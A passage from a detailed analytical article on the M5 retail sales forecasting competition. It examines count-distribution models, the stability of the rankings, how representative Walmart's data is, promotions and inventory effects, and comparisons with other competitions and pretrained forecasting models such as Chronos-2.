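| MQCNN (no assumed distribution) | 0.051 | 0.451 | 0.712 | 0.709 | 0.609 | 0.213 | 0.084 | 0.351 |
| Competition winner | 0.050 | 0.444 | 0.698 | 0.687 | 0.585 | 0.182 | 0.055 | 0.336 |

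Changing this one setting cut the mean loss by 21% and closed about nine-tenths of the gap to the winner. More than half of the improvement came from the 0.975 and 0.995 quantiles. Student's t-distribution is symmetric, so it can't combine many zeros with a long upper tail.

The median forecast also improved, by 8%. DeepAR trains by maximizing the likelihood of past sales, so a different distribution also changes how the network learns. The 21% improvement therefore reflects both a better-shaped distribution and better training.

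The negative binomial fixed DeepAR's bad default distribution but gave it almost no advantage over MQCNN, which forecasts quantiles directly and learns their shape from the data without assuming a distribution. With 30,490 series to train on, a flexible model can learn that sales have many zeros and a long tail.

### When assumptions can replace flexibility

The sixth-placed model fits only three numbers per series, but across 30,490 product-store series they add up to more than 91,000. The winners' nine quantile models for this level of aggregation had at most about 324,000 leaves in total, less than four times as many. The main difference is that De Rezende and colleagues estimated each series' level and overdispersion from that series alone, while every split in the winners' trees drew on many series.

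Explicit count models work at the product-store level because a few assumptions capture most of what can be predicted. Nearly every series has many small counts, a drifting level and a weekly pattern similar to its department's. A flexible model has to learn these regularities from noisy data, and any further patterns are hard to distinguish from chance. Total sales are less affected by chance and their mean depends on more factors, so a more flexible model of the mean can improve forecasts more.

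Damato, Rubattu and colleagues (2026), in *Intermittent time series forecasting*, test local and pooled models more broadly. On the M5 product-store series, a small pooled neural network called TiDE beat all five local models at every quantile they tested, from 0.5 to 0.99. Neither TiDE nor the local models had price or calendar data. The choice of distribution for TiDE made a noticeable difference only at the 0.99 quantile, where the Tweedie distribution was better than the negative binomial.

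The test did not include the sixth-placed model, so it does not show that TiDE would beat it. TiDE received the last 112 days of sales, enough to learn a shared weekly pattern. The best local model, a Gaussian process with a Tweedie distribution, had no weekly pattern, though the multipliers of de Rezende and colleagues would have supplied one. Part of TiDE's lead may therefore come from a weekly pattern that a simpler model could also include.

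Another local model in the test, GAS-NB, did have a seasonal pattern and a negative binomial distribution, but it estimated the pattern separately for each series. On M5 it was slightly better than historical quantiles at the median and much worse at the 0.99 quantile, where its loss was 2.24 and theirs was 1.24. Its point forecasts had more than twice the error of historical averages. These results fit the idea that seasonal effects need to be pooled across series, but the researchers wrote their own version of GAS-NB, so errors in their code could also explain the results.

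Software makes a large difference for such models. iETS, a local model that forecasts the chance of a sale and its size separately, had a loss of 3.23 at the 0.99 quantile on M5 in the earlier Gaussian-process experiments, but 1.39 in the later comparison, which used a newer version of the same package. The historical quantiles scored almost the same both times, so the slightly different selection of series can't explain the change. A poor result for a count model may reflect a poor implementation, as Kolassa's 3.034 probably does.

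Combining flexible trees with an explicit distribution did not work well either. Damato, Rubattu and colleagues trained LightGBM to output the parameters of a distribution, and found the method slow and unstable, with large differences between runs. With the Tweedie distribution, the method failed on M5 for numerical reasons. The software could not put the series on a common scale, and the inputs were little more than past sales, dates and series codes. The winners of M5 had much better features and trained on pinball loss, so their success does not conflict with this result.

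A retailer could use different methods at different levels, such as a count model for products in each store and boosted trees for totals. In the competition, this would hardly have improved the score. Even if the sixth-placed team's loss at level 12 was 5% lower than the winners', using its forecasts for that level and the winners' for the other 11 would have improved the winning score by only about 0.001.

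## Whether the result holds for other periods and retailers

The ranking in the uncertainty track was based on 28 days of sales at ten stores of one retailer. The winner might have been different over another four weeks, and a different method might have done best on another retailer's sales.

### How a contest rewards risk

Suppose 100 cautious teams and 100 risky teams enter a contest. The cautious teams are equally good, but their scores in any one test period vary by chance, with a standard deviation of 2%. The risky teams are 3% worse on average, with a standard deviation of 5%. If all the scores are independent, the best cautious team should finish about 5% ahead of the cautious average and the best risky team about 9.5% ahead of that same average, so the winner will usually be a risky team even though those teams forecast worse on average.

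Kolassa thinks Kaggle's format encourages risky entries, because coming 20th is hardly better for a contestant than coming 50th, but an unusual forecast might reach the top ten. He suspects most contestants take this risk without realising it.

### How stable the ranking was

Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021), in *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, tested how much the order of the top 50 teams in the accuracy track depended on which series and days were scored. They split the product-store series at random into two halves, ranked the teams on each half and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order in both halves, and 0 means no relation. They averaged the correlations over 76 random splits, then made a similar comparison between the first and last 14 days of the test period.

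| Sales used for the ranking | Correlation between halves of the products | Correlation between the first and last 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 levels, with the official weights | 0.56 | −0.14 |
| Level 1 (all sales) | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Level 4 (category) | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Level 9 (department in a store) | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Level 10 (product) | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Level 12 (product in a store) | 0.93 | 0.74 |

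Among the top five teams, the correlation between halves over all levels was only 0.29. The combined ranking was less stable than the ranking at any single level, probably because different teams did well at different levels.

The 50 teams' overall ranking in the first fortnight did not predict their ranking in the second. The correlation was −0.14, and with 50 teams, chance alone produces correlations of about that size. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore go too far when they interpret it as a sign that the better a team did in the first fortnight, the worse it did in the second. The 50 teams were also the best of 5,507 and had similar scores, so including the weaker teams would probably have raised all the correlations.

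The second fortnight is also further from the forecast date, and some methods may be better at short horizons. But the product-store rankings stayed fairly stable over the same days, so the longer horizon is unlikely to be the main reason the overall ranking changed.

A team's rank for total sales depended heavily on how close its forecasts came to the overall level of sales during the four-week test period. In a further test, the researchers multiplied each team's forecasts by whatever constant gave it the lowest error in that period, then ranked the teams again. The new ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the old one for product-store sales, but only 0.62 for total sales.

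The uncertainty track used the same test period and level weights as the accuracy track, so small differences in its ranking are probably unreliable too. Hewamalage and colleagues still expect broad conclusions, such as the effectiveness of decision trees, to hold. This is plausible, but their experiment did not test it because they compared individual teams rather than types of method.

### The same methods in five test periods

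Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested the methods on five consecutive 28-day periods, the last of which was the competition's test period, ending on 19 June 2016. They say the first period started on 1 January 2016, but five consecutive 28-day periods ending on 19 June would start on 1 February.

They trained two LightGBM models on all 30,490 product-store series, one recursive and one non-recursive, with features from Im's winning entry. They added up the product forecasts to get the totals, as most leading teams did. They also ran Im's published code.

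For comparison, they trained one LightGBM model on the 70 series of sales by store and department. They divided each forecast among the products according to their shares of the last four weeks' sales, then added up the product forecasts to get the larger totals. They also fitted a separate linear regression to each product in each store. The table gives the error on the accuracy track's measure over all 12 levels, where lower is better.

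| Test period in 2016 | Pooled trees, recursive | Pooled trees, non-recursive | Im's winning method | Department-level trees | Separate regressions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–28 February | 0.597 | 0.680 | 0.617 | 0.534 | 0.852 |
| 29 February–27 March | 0.669 | 0.683 | 0.632 | 0.631 | 0.706 |
| 28 March–24 April | 0.658 | 0.515 | 0.518 | 0.509 | 0.592 |
| 25 April–22 May (public leaderboard) | 0.477 | 0.652 | 0.634 | 0.576 | 0.661 |
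| 23 May–19 June (final test) | 0.660 | 0.510 | 0.518 | 0.567 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.584 | 0.563 | 0.696 |

The recursive model had by far the lowest error in the public leaderboard period, but in the final test that followed, its error was 29% higher than the non-recursive model's. A contestant who trusted the leaderboard would have picked the wrong model. The non-recursive model on its own would have beaten Im's method in the final test, although it was worse in three of the other four periods.

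The fourth-placed team in the accuracy track used a similar non-recursive method. Its errors were 0.630, 0.656, 0.509 and 0.613 in the first four periods and 0.535 in the final test. The team was very surprised to come fourth after such poor results in most of its own tests.

Almost all of this instability came from the totals. Between the best and worst periods, the error of Im's method ranged from 0.201 to 0.540 for total sales, but only from 0.823 to 0.866 for product-store sales. At the product-store level, the recursive pooled model beat the separate regressions by 9% to 11% in every period. But the regressions did not use past sales as inputs, so pooling may account for only part of that gain.

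Adding up product forecasts makes the totals unstable because small errors shared by many products do not cancel. If the forecasts are right on average, then:

> error variance of the total = sum of the products' error variances + 2 × sum of the error covariances for all pairs of products

Training on product sales reduces the variances of the individual errors but doesn't account for their covariances. Suppose the forecast error for each product in each store has a standard deviation of 2 units. If the errors are independent, the error in the total for all 30,490 series has a standard deviation of about 350 units, or 0.9% of daily sales of 40,000. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.001, that standard deviation rises to about 1,960 units, or 5%. A correlation that small would be almost impossible to notice in the product forecasts.

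The department-level model did better on average because its training penalized errors shared by products in the same department. Because it ignored the details of individual products, its errors at the product-store level were up to about 4% higher than the recursive pooled model's. Ma and Fildes then used the department-level model for levels 1 to 9 and an equal-weight average of the two pooled models for the product levels, and reconciled the forecasts. The reconciled forecasts had an average error of 0.557, about 5% lower than that of Im's method. However, they tested only one intermediate level, and another might have worked less well.

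Dividing the products among more models made little difference to accuracy at the bottom level. Over the five periods, one recursive model trained on all the products had only about 1% lower error than 70 models, each trained on one department in one store.

Ma and Fildes call the final ranking "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend that future competitions use several test periods. Their evidence supports that description for the order of the leading teams, but it does not show that simple methods would have won in other periods. They did not rerun exponential smoothing, the best benchmark in the accuracy track.

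Their criticism applies more directly to Nasios and Vogklis, who added up product forecasts to get their medians for the totals, than to the winners of the uncertainty track, who trained separate models for the totals and validated them on whole years. A lead of 3% or 5% could still easily disappear in another period. Even the winners' 25% lead over ARIMA may have been larger or smaller than usual, since the gap between two reasonable LightGBM models changed by more than that from one month to the next.

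### What luck can't explain

In the accuracy track, 7.5% of teams beat exponential smoothing, and Kolassa suggests, provocatively, that a company could treat that share as a rough estimate of its own chance of doing so. Exponential smoothing also had a lower squared error than all of the top five entries on 19.3% of the series. He advises companies to test simple methods before they spend heavily on data scientists.

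If many teams gave up early, the 7.5% is a poor guide to what a serious effort could achieve. But Kolassa points out that even then, building a standard machine-learning system is not enough to beat exponential smoothing.

He also argues that overfitting to the leaderboard can't fully explain why gradient boosting keeps doing well in competitions. Luck can put one LightGBM team ahead of another, but it is unlikely to make the same type of method win every time. Popularity could explain the repeated wins, since a method that many good contestants use will often win. The product-store results of Ma and Fildes are better evidence than the number of wins because they compare fixed methods. In those results, boosted trees beat the regressions in all five periods.

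Forecasters hold similar views. In *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022) invited 73 experts to take a survey, and 17 replied. Most rejected the idea that machine learning's success in M5 was a coincidence, but 60% of their answers about why it had won for the first time mentioned the data set. One of seven experts they interviewed separately said that first place in M5 was no better than fifth or tenth. The same expert was impressed that a method that came fourth in M4 had come 47th in M5, still in the top 1%.

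### Comparing Walmart with other grocers

*Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* compares the product-store series from M5 with sales from two other grocers. Corporación Favorita supplied 174,654 series from 54 stores in Ecuador for an earlier Kaggle competition. A large Greek supermarket chain supplied 7,248 series, recorded by warehouse, from April 2018 to May 2020, a period that includes the first Covid-19 lockdown.

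The researchers described each series with 42 statistics, such as the share of days without sales and the strength of the trend. They used t-SNE to map the series so that similar ones were close together, then divided the map into 900 squares. Only 2.5% of Favorita's series and 0.4% of the Greek series fell in squares with no M5 series. The researchers, who include organisers of M5, conclude that the differences are small and that the findings can be relevant to other retailers.

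M5 therefore contains some examples of nearly every kind of series the other two retailers have, but in very different proportions. Coverage doesn't measure these proportions, because one M5 series is enough for a square to count as covered. In the table, "erratic" series have sales on most days but in very uneven quantities.

| Retailer | Intermittent | Lumpy | Smooth | Erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
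| Walmart (M5) | 73% | 17% | 7% | 3% |
| Greek chain | 30% | 42% | 11% | 18% |
| Corporación Favorita | 25% | 31% | 23% | 21% |

These proportions can change which method looks best. Suppose method A is 10% better than method B on intermittent and lumpy series and 10% worse on the rest. If every series counts equally, A is about 8% better on the M5 data but only about 1% better at Favorita. If A is also slower or harder to maintain, Favorita might reasonably choose B.

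The choice of statistics may also have made the retailers look more alike. The researchers kept only statistics that differed between states, stores or types of product within M5. If the effect of heavy promotions hardly varies within M5 because Walmart runs few of them, this step could have removed the statistics that distinguish Walmart from other retailers.

The comparison also leaves out prices, promotions and other inputs, and covers only physical shops that mainly sell groceries. The researchers warn that online retailers and sellers of medicines or technology may have different patterns.

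Seaman and Bowman (2022), two forecasters writing about Walmart's own work, say in *Applicability of the M5 to Forecasting at Walmart* that the competition closely parallels the difficulties of forecasting in industry. This suggests that the task was realistic, but it isn't evidence that the winning methods would improve on the forecasts Walmart already had.

### Promotions

Kolassa doubts that Walmart is typical, because it keeps prices low all year instead of relying on temporary offers. Most retailers, including Favorita and the Greek chain, rely on promotions. Promotions can vary in price, advertising, display and conditions, such as a discount for buying three units. They can also reduce sales of competing products. In his example of bottled water in a European store, the promotions with the highest sales were not those with the largest price cuts.

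Promotions increase the error from leaving out information that mattered little in M5. Suppose a product sells an average of 10 units on ordinary days and 50 on the 10% of days with a promotion, and that sales on each kind of day follow a Poisson distribution. The correct 0.975 quantile is 17 units on ordinary days and 64 on promotion days. A model without the promotion dates would forecast 55 for every day. A shop that stocked to this forecast would have more than three times the stock it needs on ordinary days and would still run out on about 22% of promotion days.

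Neither the winners of the uncertainty track nor the sixth-placed team used prices. Their accuracy shows that leaving prices out was reasonable for Walmart, but a retailer with frequent promotions could not safely copy either entry unchanged.

This objection does not necessarily favour simple methods. Kolassa suggests exponential smoothing did well in M5 partly because there were few promotions, and hopes future competitions will include them so that models with more inputs can show a clearer advantage. The Belgian study by Wellens and colleagues supports this view, because the advantage of their simple trees depended on inputs such as promotions.

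*Enhancing Demand Forecasting in Retail* (Hewage, Perera and Bandara, 2025) tested methods on normal, promotional and post-promotional periods. Sales often fall below normal after a promotion because customers have stocked up, so a forecaster who treats these weeks as ordinary will order too much. The paper used 156 weeks of data on cereal, frozen pizza, snacks and oral hygiene products from an American retailer, with 3,364 series covering 55 products in 75 stores.

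Machine learning handled the swings in sales well and improved accuracy over the whole cycle. But the traditional base-lift method, which estimates normal sales and then adjusts for the promotion, performed comparably. Its main disadvantage was the extra data cleaning. For a retailer that runs promotions, the main benefit of boosted trees over a good traditional method may therefore be automation rather than accuracy.

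### Stock-outs and changing products

M5 also left out complications other than promotions. Lokad argues that stock-outs, changes in the range of products, products that take sales from each other and unpredictable delivery times matter much more than a difference of a few percent in pinball loss. Lokad has a commercial interest in this view, but the problem with stock-outs is easy to show.

Suppose customers would buy up to 9 units of a product on a busy day, but the shop never has more than 5. Recorded sales never exceed 5, so an accurate forecast of the 0.995 quantile of sales is at most 5. If the shop stocks to that forecast, it will keep running out, and the new sales data will seem to confirm the forecast. Under M5's scoring, this forecast would do better than one that correctly predicted demand of 9. M5 had no stock records, and only those would show whether sales were limited by demand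 or by stock.

### A larger and sparser online shop

*Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* tests similar methods at a large Indonesian online retailer. One department had 246,361 series, eight times as many as M5 has at the product-store level, but only two years of history. Online shops can offer many more slow-selling products than physical shops, and 99.5% of the department's series were intermittent or lumpy. About 96% of the daily figures in the intermittent series were zero, compared with about 75% in M5.

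To avoid training a model on every series, the researchers grouped similar products into what the company calls catalogues. For example, iPhone 11 is a catalogue, and the green iPhone 11 is one product in it. Their top-down method forecasts each catalogue's sales and divides the forecast among its products, as it divides a product's total among the stores in M5. If the forecast for the catalogue is 2 units and the green version usually makes up 15% of sales, its expected sales are 0.3 units. With a Poisson distribution, the 0.9 quantile of its sales is 1 unit.

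The researchers compared this top-down approach with several others on a sample of 17,926 products, forecasting the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles for 28 days. They sorted the products by how regularly their catalogue sold. The table shows the scaled pinball loss, with equal weight for each series, and the total training time where the researchers report it. The two top-down versions assume a negative binomial distribution.

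| Forecast | Smooth | Erratic | Lumpy | Intermittent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical quantiles | 0.229 | 0.238 | 0.219 | 0.180 | |
| ARIMA | 0.360 | 0.442 | 0.528 | 0.604 | |
| LightGBM trained on pinball loss | 0.196 | 0.207 | 0.203 | 0.174 | 295 hours |
| DeepAR | 0.195 | 0.345 | 0.267 | 0.172 | 1.2 hours |
| Top-down LightGBM | 0.215 | 0.227 | 0.215 | 0.180 | 22 minutes |
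| Top-down linear regression | 0.214 | 0.225 | 0.212 | 0.174 | 15 minutes |

Training LightGBM on pinball loss, as the M5 winners did, gave the best or nearly the best forecasts in every group. But its advantage over historical quantiles fell from 14% for products in smooth catalogues to 3% for those in intermittent ones, where sparse sales leave little to predict. In a separate test of point forecasts for the intermittent group, a linear regression trained on many products did no better than each product's average.

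ARIMA, the best benchmark in the uncertainty track, did very badly here. Its loss in the intermittent group was more than three times that of historical quantiles. A large lead over ARIMA on such data would therefore be weak evidence that a method is good.

The M5 winners' approach would take less than the 295 hours, which came from training a separate model for each quantile and each of the 28 days. The winners used one model for all 28 days. Even so, the linear regression took 15 minutes and was at most about 9% worse in any group.

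The linear regression was also slightly better than the top-down LightGBM model in every group. The same happened on the Favorita data, where regression with a Poisson distribution had a loss of 0.275 for product-store sales, compared with 0.290 for the best LightGBM version and 0.300 for historical quantiles. Regression and LightGBM are both global models, so training across series helped at a second grocer, but trees had no advantage over the simpler model. The only inputs were the last 100 days of sales. Without prices, promotions or calendar data, there are few combined effects that trees can capture and a linear regression misses.

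The method's top-50 score on M5 is only for product-store sales (level 12), not the overall ranking, so it is less impressive than it sounds. All the versions with a Poisson distribution reached the top 50 at level 12, but only one version did at level 10, which covers total sales of each product. Kolassa's simple count benchmarks were also competitive with the top 50 at level 12, so the standard there was not very high.

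The best distribution differed between retailers too. The negative binomial usually did better on the online data, while the Poisson did better on product-store sales at Favorita and in M5. The researchers suggest that the negative binomial's variance estimates were too high in M5 because the long sales histories included old changes in the level of sales. A retailer with a long history could estimate the variance from recent data only.

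### Whether better forecasts save money

A retailer benefits from a better forecast only if it leads to a better decision. Kolassa argues that pack sizes often prevent this, because shops must order most products in packs. He also used six simple methods to forecast the 0.975 quantile of sales for M5 products. Depending on the method, 73% to 90% of these forecasts were 6 units or fewer, and 88% to 97% were 12 or fewer. For most products, one pack of 12 would cover the forecast whichever method the shop used.

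His argument is strongest for a single order. Over many orders, the forecast also determines when the shop reorders. Suppose a shop orders a pack of 12 whenever its stock is below the forecast. With a forecast of 6, its stock after ordering varies between 6 and 17 units and averages 11.5. With a forecast of 9, it varies between 9 and 20 and averages 14.5. The average difference is 3 units, the same as if the shop could order single units, but this is an increase of only 26% rather than 50%. With either forecast, the shop is also less likely to run out than if it ordered single units, because it usually has much more stock than the forecast. Pack sizes therefore reduce the value of better forecasts but don't eliminate it.

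Makridakis and colleagues claim that small improvements in accuracy considerably reduce stock. Kolassa replies that the three studies they cite do not apply to supermarkets. One concerns the monthly sales of a whole pharmaceutical company, another aircraft parts, which are expensive and do not come in multipacks, and the third uses figures that are unrealistic for retail.

Later research by two of the M5 organisers and a colleague gives the claim only partial support. In *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025) used the M5 data to simulate shops that regularly order enough to bring their stock up to a target, including the costs of holding stock, placing orders and losing sales. Accuracy mattered more when holding stock cost about as much as losing sales, or more. When losing sales cost more than holding stock, the most accurate method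 was not always the best choice, especially for products that sell only intermittently and for shops that reorder often and receive deliveries quickly.

Many supermarkets are in the second situation. Suppose losing a sale costs a shop $1 and keeping an unsold unit for another day costs 2 cents. Ignoring pack sizes and order costs, the shop should stock up to the 0.98 quantile of demand. A method that forecasts the median very well but the 0.98 quantile poorly could have a lower average pinball loss than its rivals and still cost the shop more.

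In the simulations by Wellens and colleagues, by contrast, better forecasts saved money. They also reduced the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customers' purchases cause larger swings in a shop's orders to its suppliers. Part of the tree-based models' large lead over traditional methods came from information about promotions, and even Kolassa expects accuracy to matter during promotions. These results are a better reason to invest in forecasting than the gap of a few percent between the leading M5 teams.

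The M5 score used only one final set of forecasts from each team, so it did not measure how much a model's forecasts change when a retailer retrains it. Such changes matter to retailers, who work with their forecasts every week. According to *Measuring Time Series Forecast Stability for Demand Planning* (2025), planners often prefer consistent forecasts to slightly more accurate ones. If a forecast changes a lot although the inputs have barely changed, they have to spend time checking it and may stop trusting the system. A model that uses random subsets of the data, as many boosted-tree models do, can produce different forecasts after each retraining, even on identical data.

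## Other kinds of forecasting and newer methods

Several features of the M5 task suited a tree model trained on many series:

- Walmart supplied thousands of related series, so a model could learn from one product how others behave.
- Teams knew some useful inputs in advance, such as weekdays, holidays and SNAP days.
- The forecasts covered only four weeks, so recent sales were still a good guide.
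- Shopping habits changed slowly, so patterns from earlier years still applied.
- New sales figures arrive every day, which gives forecasters many chances to find and correct errors.

Other forecasting problems lack some of these features, so comparing them with M5 suggests which features matter. The comparison is rough because the competitions also took place in different years, with different software.

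### Six earlier Kaggle competitions

Bojer and Meldgaard compared the winners of six Kaggle competitions with the naive and seasonal naive forecasts. The table shows how much lower each winner's error was than the error of the better of these two forecasts.

| Competition | Series | Forecast period | Winner's methods | Error reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart departments (2014) | 3,331 | 39 weeks | Statistical | 27% |
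| Walmart in stormy weather (2015) | 255 | 7 days | Statistical | 30% |
| Rossmann drugstores (2015) | 1,115 | 48 days | Boosted trees | 74% |
| Wikipedia page views (2017) | about 145,000 | 42 days | Neural networks | 27% |
| Favorita groceries (2018) | about 210,000 | 16 days | Boosted trees and neural networks | 60% |
| Restaurant visits in Japan (2018) | 821 | 39 days | Boosted trees and neural networks | 27% |

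The competitions used different error measures, so small differences between the rows mean little. In the M5 uncertainty track, the winning entry's loss was about 41% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's.

Having many related series was not enough for tree-based methods to win. The 2014 competition used Walmart's weekly sales by department. The winner used patterns shared across stores to remove noise from each series, then forecast each one with standard statistical methods. The third-place entry took a weighted average of the two closest weeks in the previous year and adjusted it for growth and warm days, and its error was only 4% higher than the winner's. Weekly department sales are much smoother than daily product sales, and the extra inputs, such as fuel prices and unemployment, contained little useful information. But boosted-tree software was new or unavailable at the time of the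 two Walmart competitions, so Bojer and Meldgaard say we can't know whether statistical methods would still win them.

Known inputs mattered far more at Rossmann, where contestants had the dates of promotions and holidays. The winner's error was 74% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's and 31% lower than that of a very simple forecast, the median of past sales for the same store, weekday, year and promotion status. This implies that the simple median removed about 60% of the seasonal naive forecast's error. Much of the winner's improvement over the seasonal naive forecast therefore came from comparing similar days, which doesn't require trees.

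The Wikipedia data had no useful outside inputs, and neural networks took six of the top eight places. Eighth place went to an entry that combined medians of past page views with a Kalman filter, a statistical method that updates its estimate after each observation. That entry's error was about 6% higher than the winner's.

Favorita was the most similar to M5, with daily sales by product and store and a forecast period of 16 days. The winner trained on no more than five months of the available data, although this prevented the models from learning yearly patterns. The 50th-placed entry's error was only about 3% higher than the winner's. In the restaurant competition, contestants had just 15 months of history but knew about advance reservations. A Kalman filter finished 33rd, only 2.4% behind the winner.

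Bojer and Meldgaard conclude that machine learning does better than statistical methods when series have many zeros or come with useful outside information. The six results fit this conclusion, but six competitions are too few to separate the two explanations. Many contestants also never described their methods.

### Removing the conditions one at a time

Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, tested some of the conditions more directly by training LightGBM on M5, Favorita, a data set of breakfast foods, and six product categories from Dominick's, a Chicago supermarket chain. They used the accuracy track's error measure, so their results concern point forecasts.

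One test measured how much known inputs mattered by replacing each planned price with the regular price and removing promotions, events and SNAP days from the forecast period. The model still had the weekday as an input. LightGBM's error for product-store sales rose by less than 1% on M5, but by 34% for soft drinks and 41% for breakfast foods. These figures probably overstate the value of the inputs, because a model retrained without them could have adapted. Even with that bias, the increase on M5 was so small that known prices and events were clearly not the reason tree-based models forecast its individual products well. They matter more for total sales, where even two calendar inputs greatly improved exponential smoothing.

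The researchers also extended the forecast period from 28 days to 364. On M5, LightGBM's average error was 39% lower than the seasonal naive forecast's over 28 days and 21% lower over 364 days. The two tests covered different dates, so part of the difference may be due to chance. A short forecast period seems to increase the trees' advantage over this simple method, but they beat it over the longer period too.

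In a third experiment, Iyer and Dabbeeru left a fifth of the M5 products out of training. LightGBM still had these products' recent sales as inputs, but its forecasts added up to only 84% of what the stores sold. Most of the shortfall came from the product codes, which were not in the training data. Without codes, the forecasts added up to 97% of actual sales, but the model became slightly less accurate for products it had trained on. The winners of the uncertainty track had left out product codes, which would make their method easier to apply to a changing range of products. These results do not cover newly launched products with no sales history.

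### Unrelated series and energy forecasts

M4's series were mostly unrelated and not aligned in time, and contestants had no outside inputs. The two best entries learned from many series at once, but both combined machine learning with statistical methods. The runner-up used boosted trees only to decide how much weight to give each of several statistical forecasts. Training across series can help even when the series are unrelated, but in M4 it worked best when combined with statistical models.

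The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 (GEFCom2014) was the opposite case, with very few series but informative inputs. It had one series for electricity demand, one for electricity prices, ten for wind farm output and three for solar plant output. Teams forecast 99 quantiles of each, and the organisers scored the forecasts by pinball loss. The wind and solar teams received weather forecasts for each site.

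Gradient boosting won the wind track, and a combination of gradient boosting and a method that looks up similar past cases won the solar track. Additive models, which fit a smooth curve for each input and sum the curves, won the other two. Each site had thousands of hourly observations, and the relationship between wind speed and power output is much the same from one month to the next. Trees can forecast well without thousands of series when the relationship is stable and the input is good.

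### Financial markets

The M6 competition tested forecasting where prices already reflect most of what people know. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) describes 12 consecutive rounds from March 2022 to early 2023. The assets were 50 American stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are funds that investors can trade like a single share. In each round, teams forecast how the assets would rank by return over the next four weeks, giving the probability that each asset would finish in each fifth of the ranking.

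The ranked probability score measures the squared gaps between forecast and actual cumulative probabilities:

> RPS = (1/5) × Σ (forecast probability of group j or lower − outcome)²

Here the outcome is 1 if the asset finished in group j or lower and 0 otherwise, and the sum covers all five groups. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 20% for every group scores 0.16 on average.

Of the 163 teams that entered at the start, only 38 beat this equal-probability forecast over the whole year, and the best team beat it by 2.2%. The median team scored 0.162, slightly worse than the equal-probability forecast. Only three teams beat that forecast in all 12 rounds.

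Forecasters could get much of the possible gain by knowing which assets fluctuate most, without predicting which would rise. ETFs usually hold many assets, so they tend to finish near the middle of the ranking, while single stocks more often finish near the top or bottom. *An adaptive volatility method for probabilistic forecasting* (2023) describes a very simple M6 forecast that used only past frequencies for ETFs and stocks.

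Suppose an ETF has a 30% chance of finishing in the middle fifth and a 15% chance of finishing in each extreme fifth, while a stock has a 10% chance of finishing in the middle fifth and a 25% chance of finishing in each extreme fifth. Forecasting these probabilities lowers the expected score from 0.160 to 0.158, a gain of about 1.3%, which would be more than half of the best team's margin.

No type of method clearly won. Among the top 5% of teams, four used time-series methods and three used machine learning. *Quasi-average predictions and regression to the trend* (2024) describes the eighth-placed entry, which scored 0.1573, compared with 0.1565 for the best entry.

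Teams could see their scores every day and change their forecasts every four weeks, but the number of new submissions had little relation to performance. The average of all the teams' original forecasts beat equal probabilities, although most individual teams did not.

Like M5, M6 had related series, long price histories and a four-week forecast period, but it lacked a stable pattern that forecasters could use to predict returns. When such a pattern becomes widely known, investors trade on it and it tends to disappear. By contrast, predicting Walmart's Saturday sales does not make its customers shop less that day.

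### Pretrained models

M5 teams trained their models on Walmart's sales. A pretrained forecasting model instead learns from a large collection of other series and can then forecast new ones without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting. Pretraining extends the idea of a global model from one retailer's products to series from many fields.

Chronos-2, which Amazon researchers developed, is one of the leading models of this type. According to Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos-2*, it has 120 million parameters and produces a forecast in four steps:

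1. It rescales each series, so that a product selling 1,000 units a day and one selling two are on a similar scale.
2. It cuts each series into short stretches and turns each stretch into a list of numbers.
3. It alternates between comparing stretches of the same series over time and comparing related series at the same time. A group of related series can include a product's sales, its price and its planned promotions.
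4. It outputs a set of quantiles for all future days at once.

Most large collections of real data contain separate series without their related inputs. To train the model to use relationships between series, the researchers therefore created artificial groups in which one series affects another, sometimes after a delay. The model's most extreme quantiles are 0.01 and 0.99, so an M5 entry would need some way to estimate the 0.005 and 0.995 quantiles.

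### Epidemics, prices and rivers

Epidemic forecasting lacks most of the conditions that helped tree-based models in M5. There are few series, the spread of a disease shifts as people become immune or change their behaviour, and nobody knows next month's contact rates.

Ansari and colleagues tested Chronos-2 on respiratory infections in 31 European countries, using 67 forecast dates from October 2024 to January 2026. They compared it with the combined forecast of RespiCast, a European project that collects forecasts from independent teams. Some of those teams use models of how infections spread, and others use statistics alone. They scored both forecasts with the weighted interval score, which is closely related to average pinball loss.

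Chronos-2 was competitive with the combined forecast one week ahead and better at longer horizons. Forecasting the countries together improved its accuracy further, so pooling helped even with 31 series. But the test covered fewer than two full winters, and neighbouring forecast dates share much of the same epidemic wave, so there were far fewer than 67 independent tests. The test also doesn't show how the model would do in the first weeks of a new disease, and it did not include boosted trees.

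Forecasts of 110 monthly series of German consumer prices, one for each product group, gave a similar result. Chronos-2 was about as accurate as ARIMA and exponential smoothing when it forecast each series separately. When it forecast related groups together, it had lower errors than either method for most groups, both 3 and 12 months ahead.

River flow forecasting is a case where training on the problem's own data is worth the effort. The data covered 1,582 German river basins, with rainfall and temperature as inputs. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast, Chronos-2 had a median score of 0.15 from past flow alone and 0.68 with weather inputs. A group of neural networks trained on all the basins scored 0.90, and Chronos-2 matched it only after further training on the same data. Like M5, the task had many related series, informative inputs and a slowly changing relationship between the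 inputs and the outcome.

Models trained for the task were not always more accurate under such conditions. At 65 sites where scientists measure the exchange of carbon and heat between land and air, Chronos-2, without further training, had lower errors than XGBoost models trained on earlier data from the sites, whether one model covered all the sites or each site had its own.

### A broad benchmark of pretrained models

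*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained models with statistical methods, trees and neural networks trained on each task. The benchmark has 100 forecasting tasks, and its data sets include M5. The skill score is the average percentage by which a model lowers the error of the seasonal naive forecast. "Overlap" is the share of tasks whose data the model's developers report using in training.

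| Model | Quantile skill | Point skill | Overlap |
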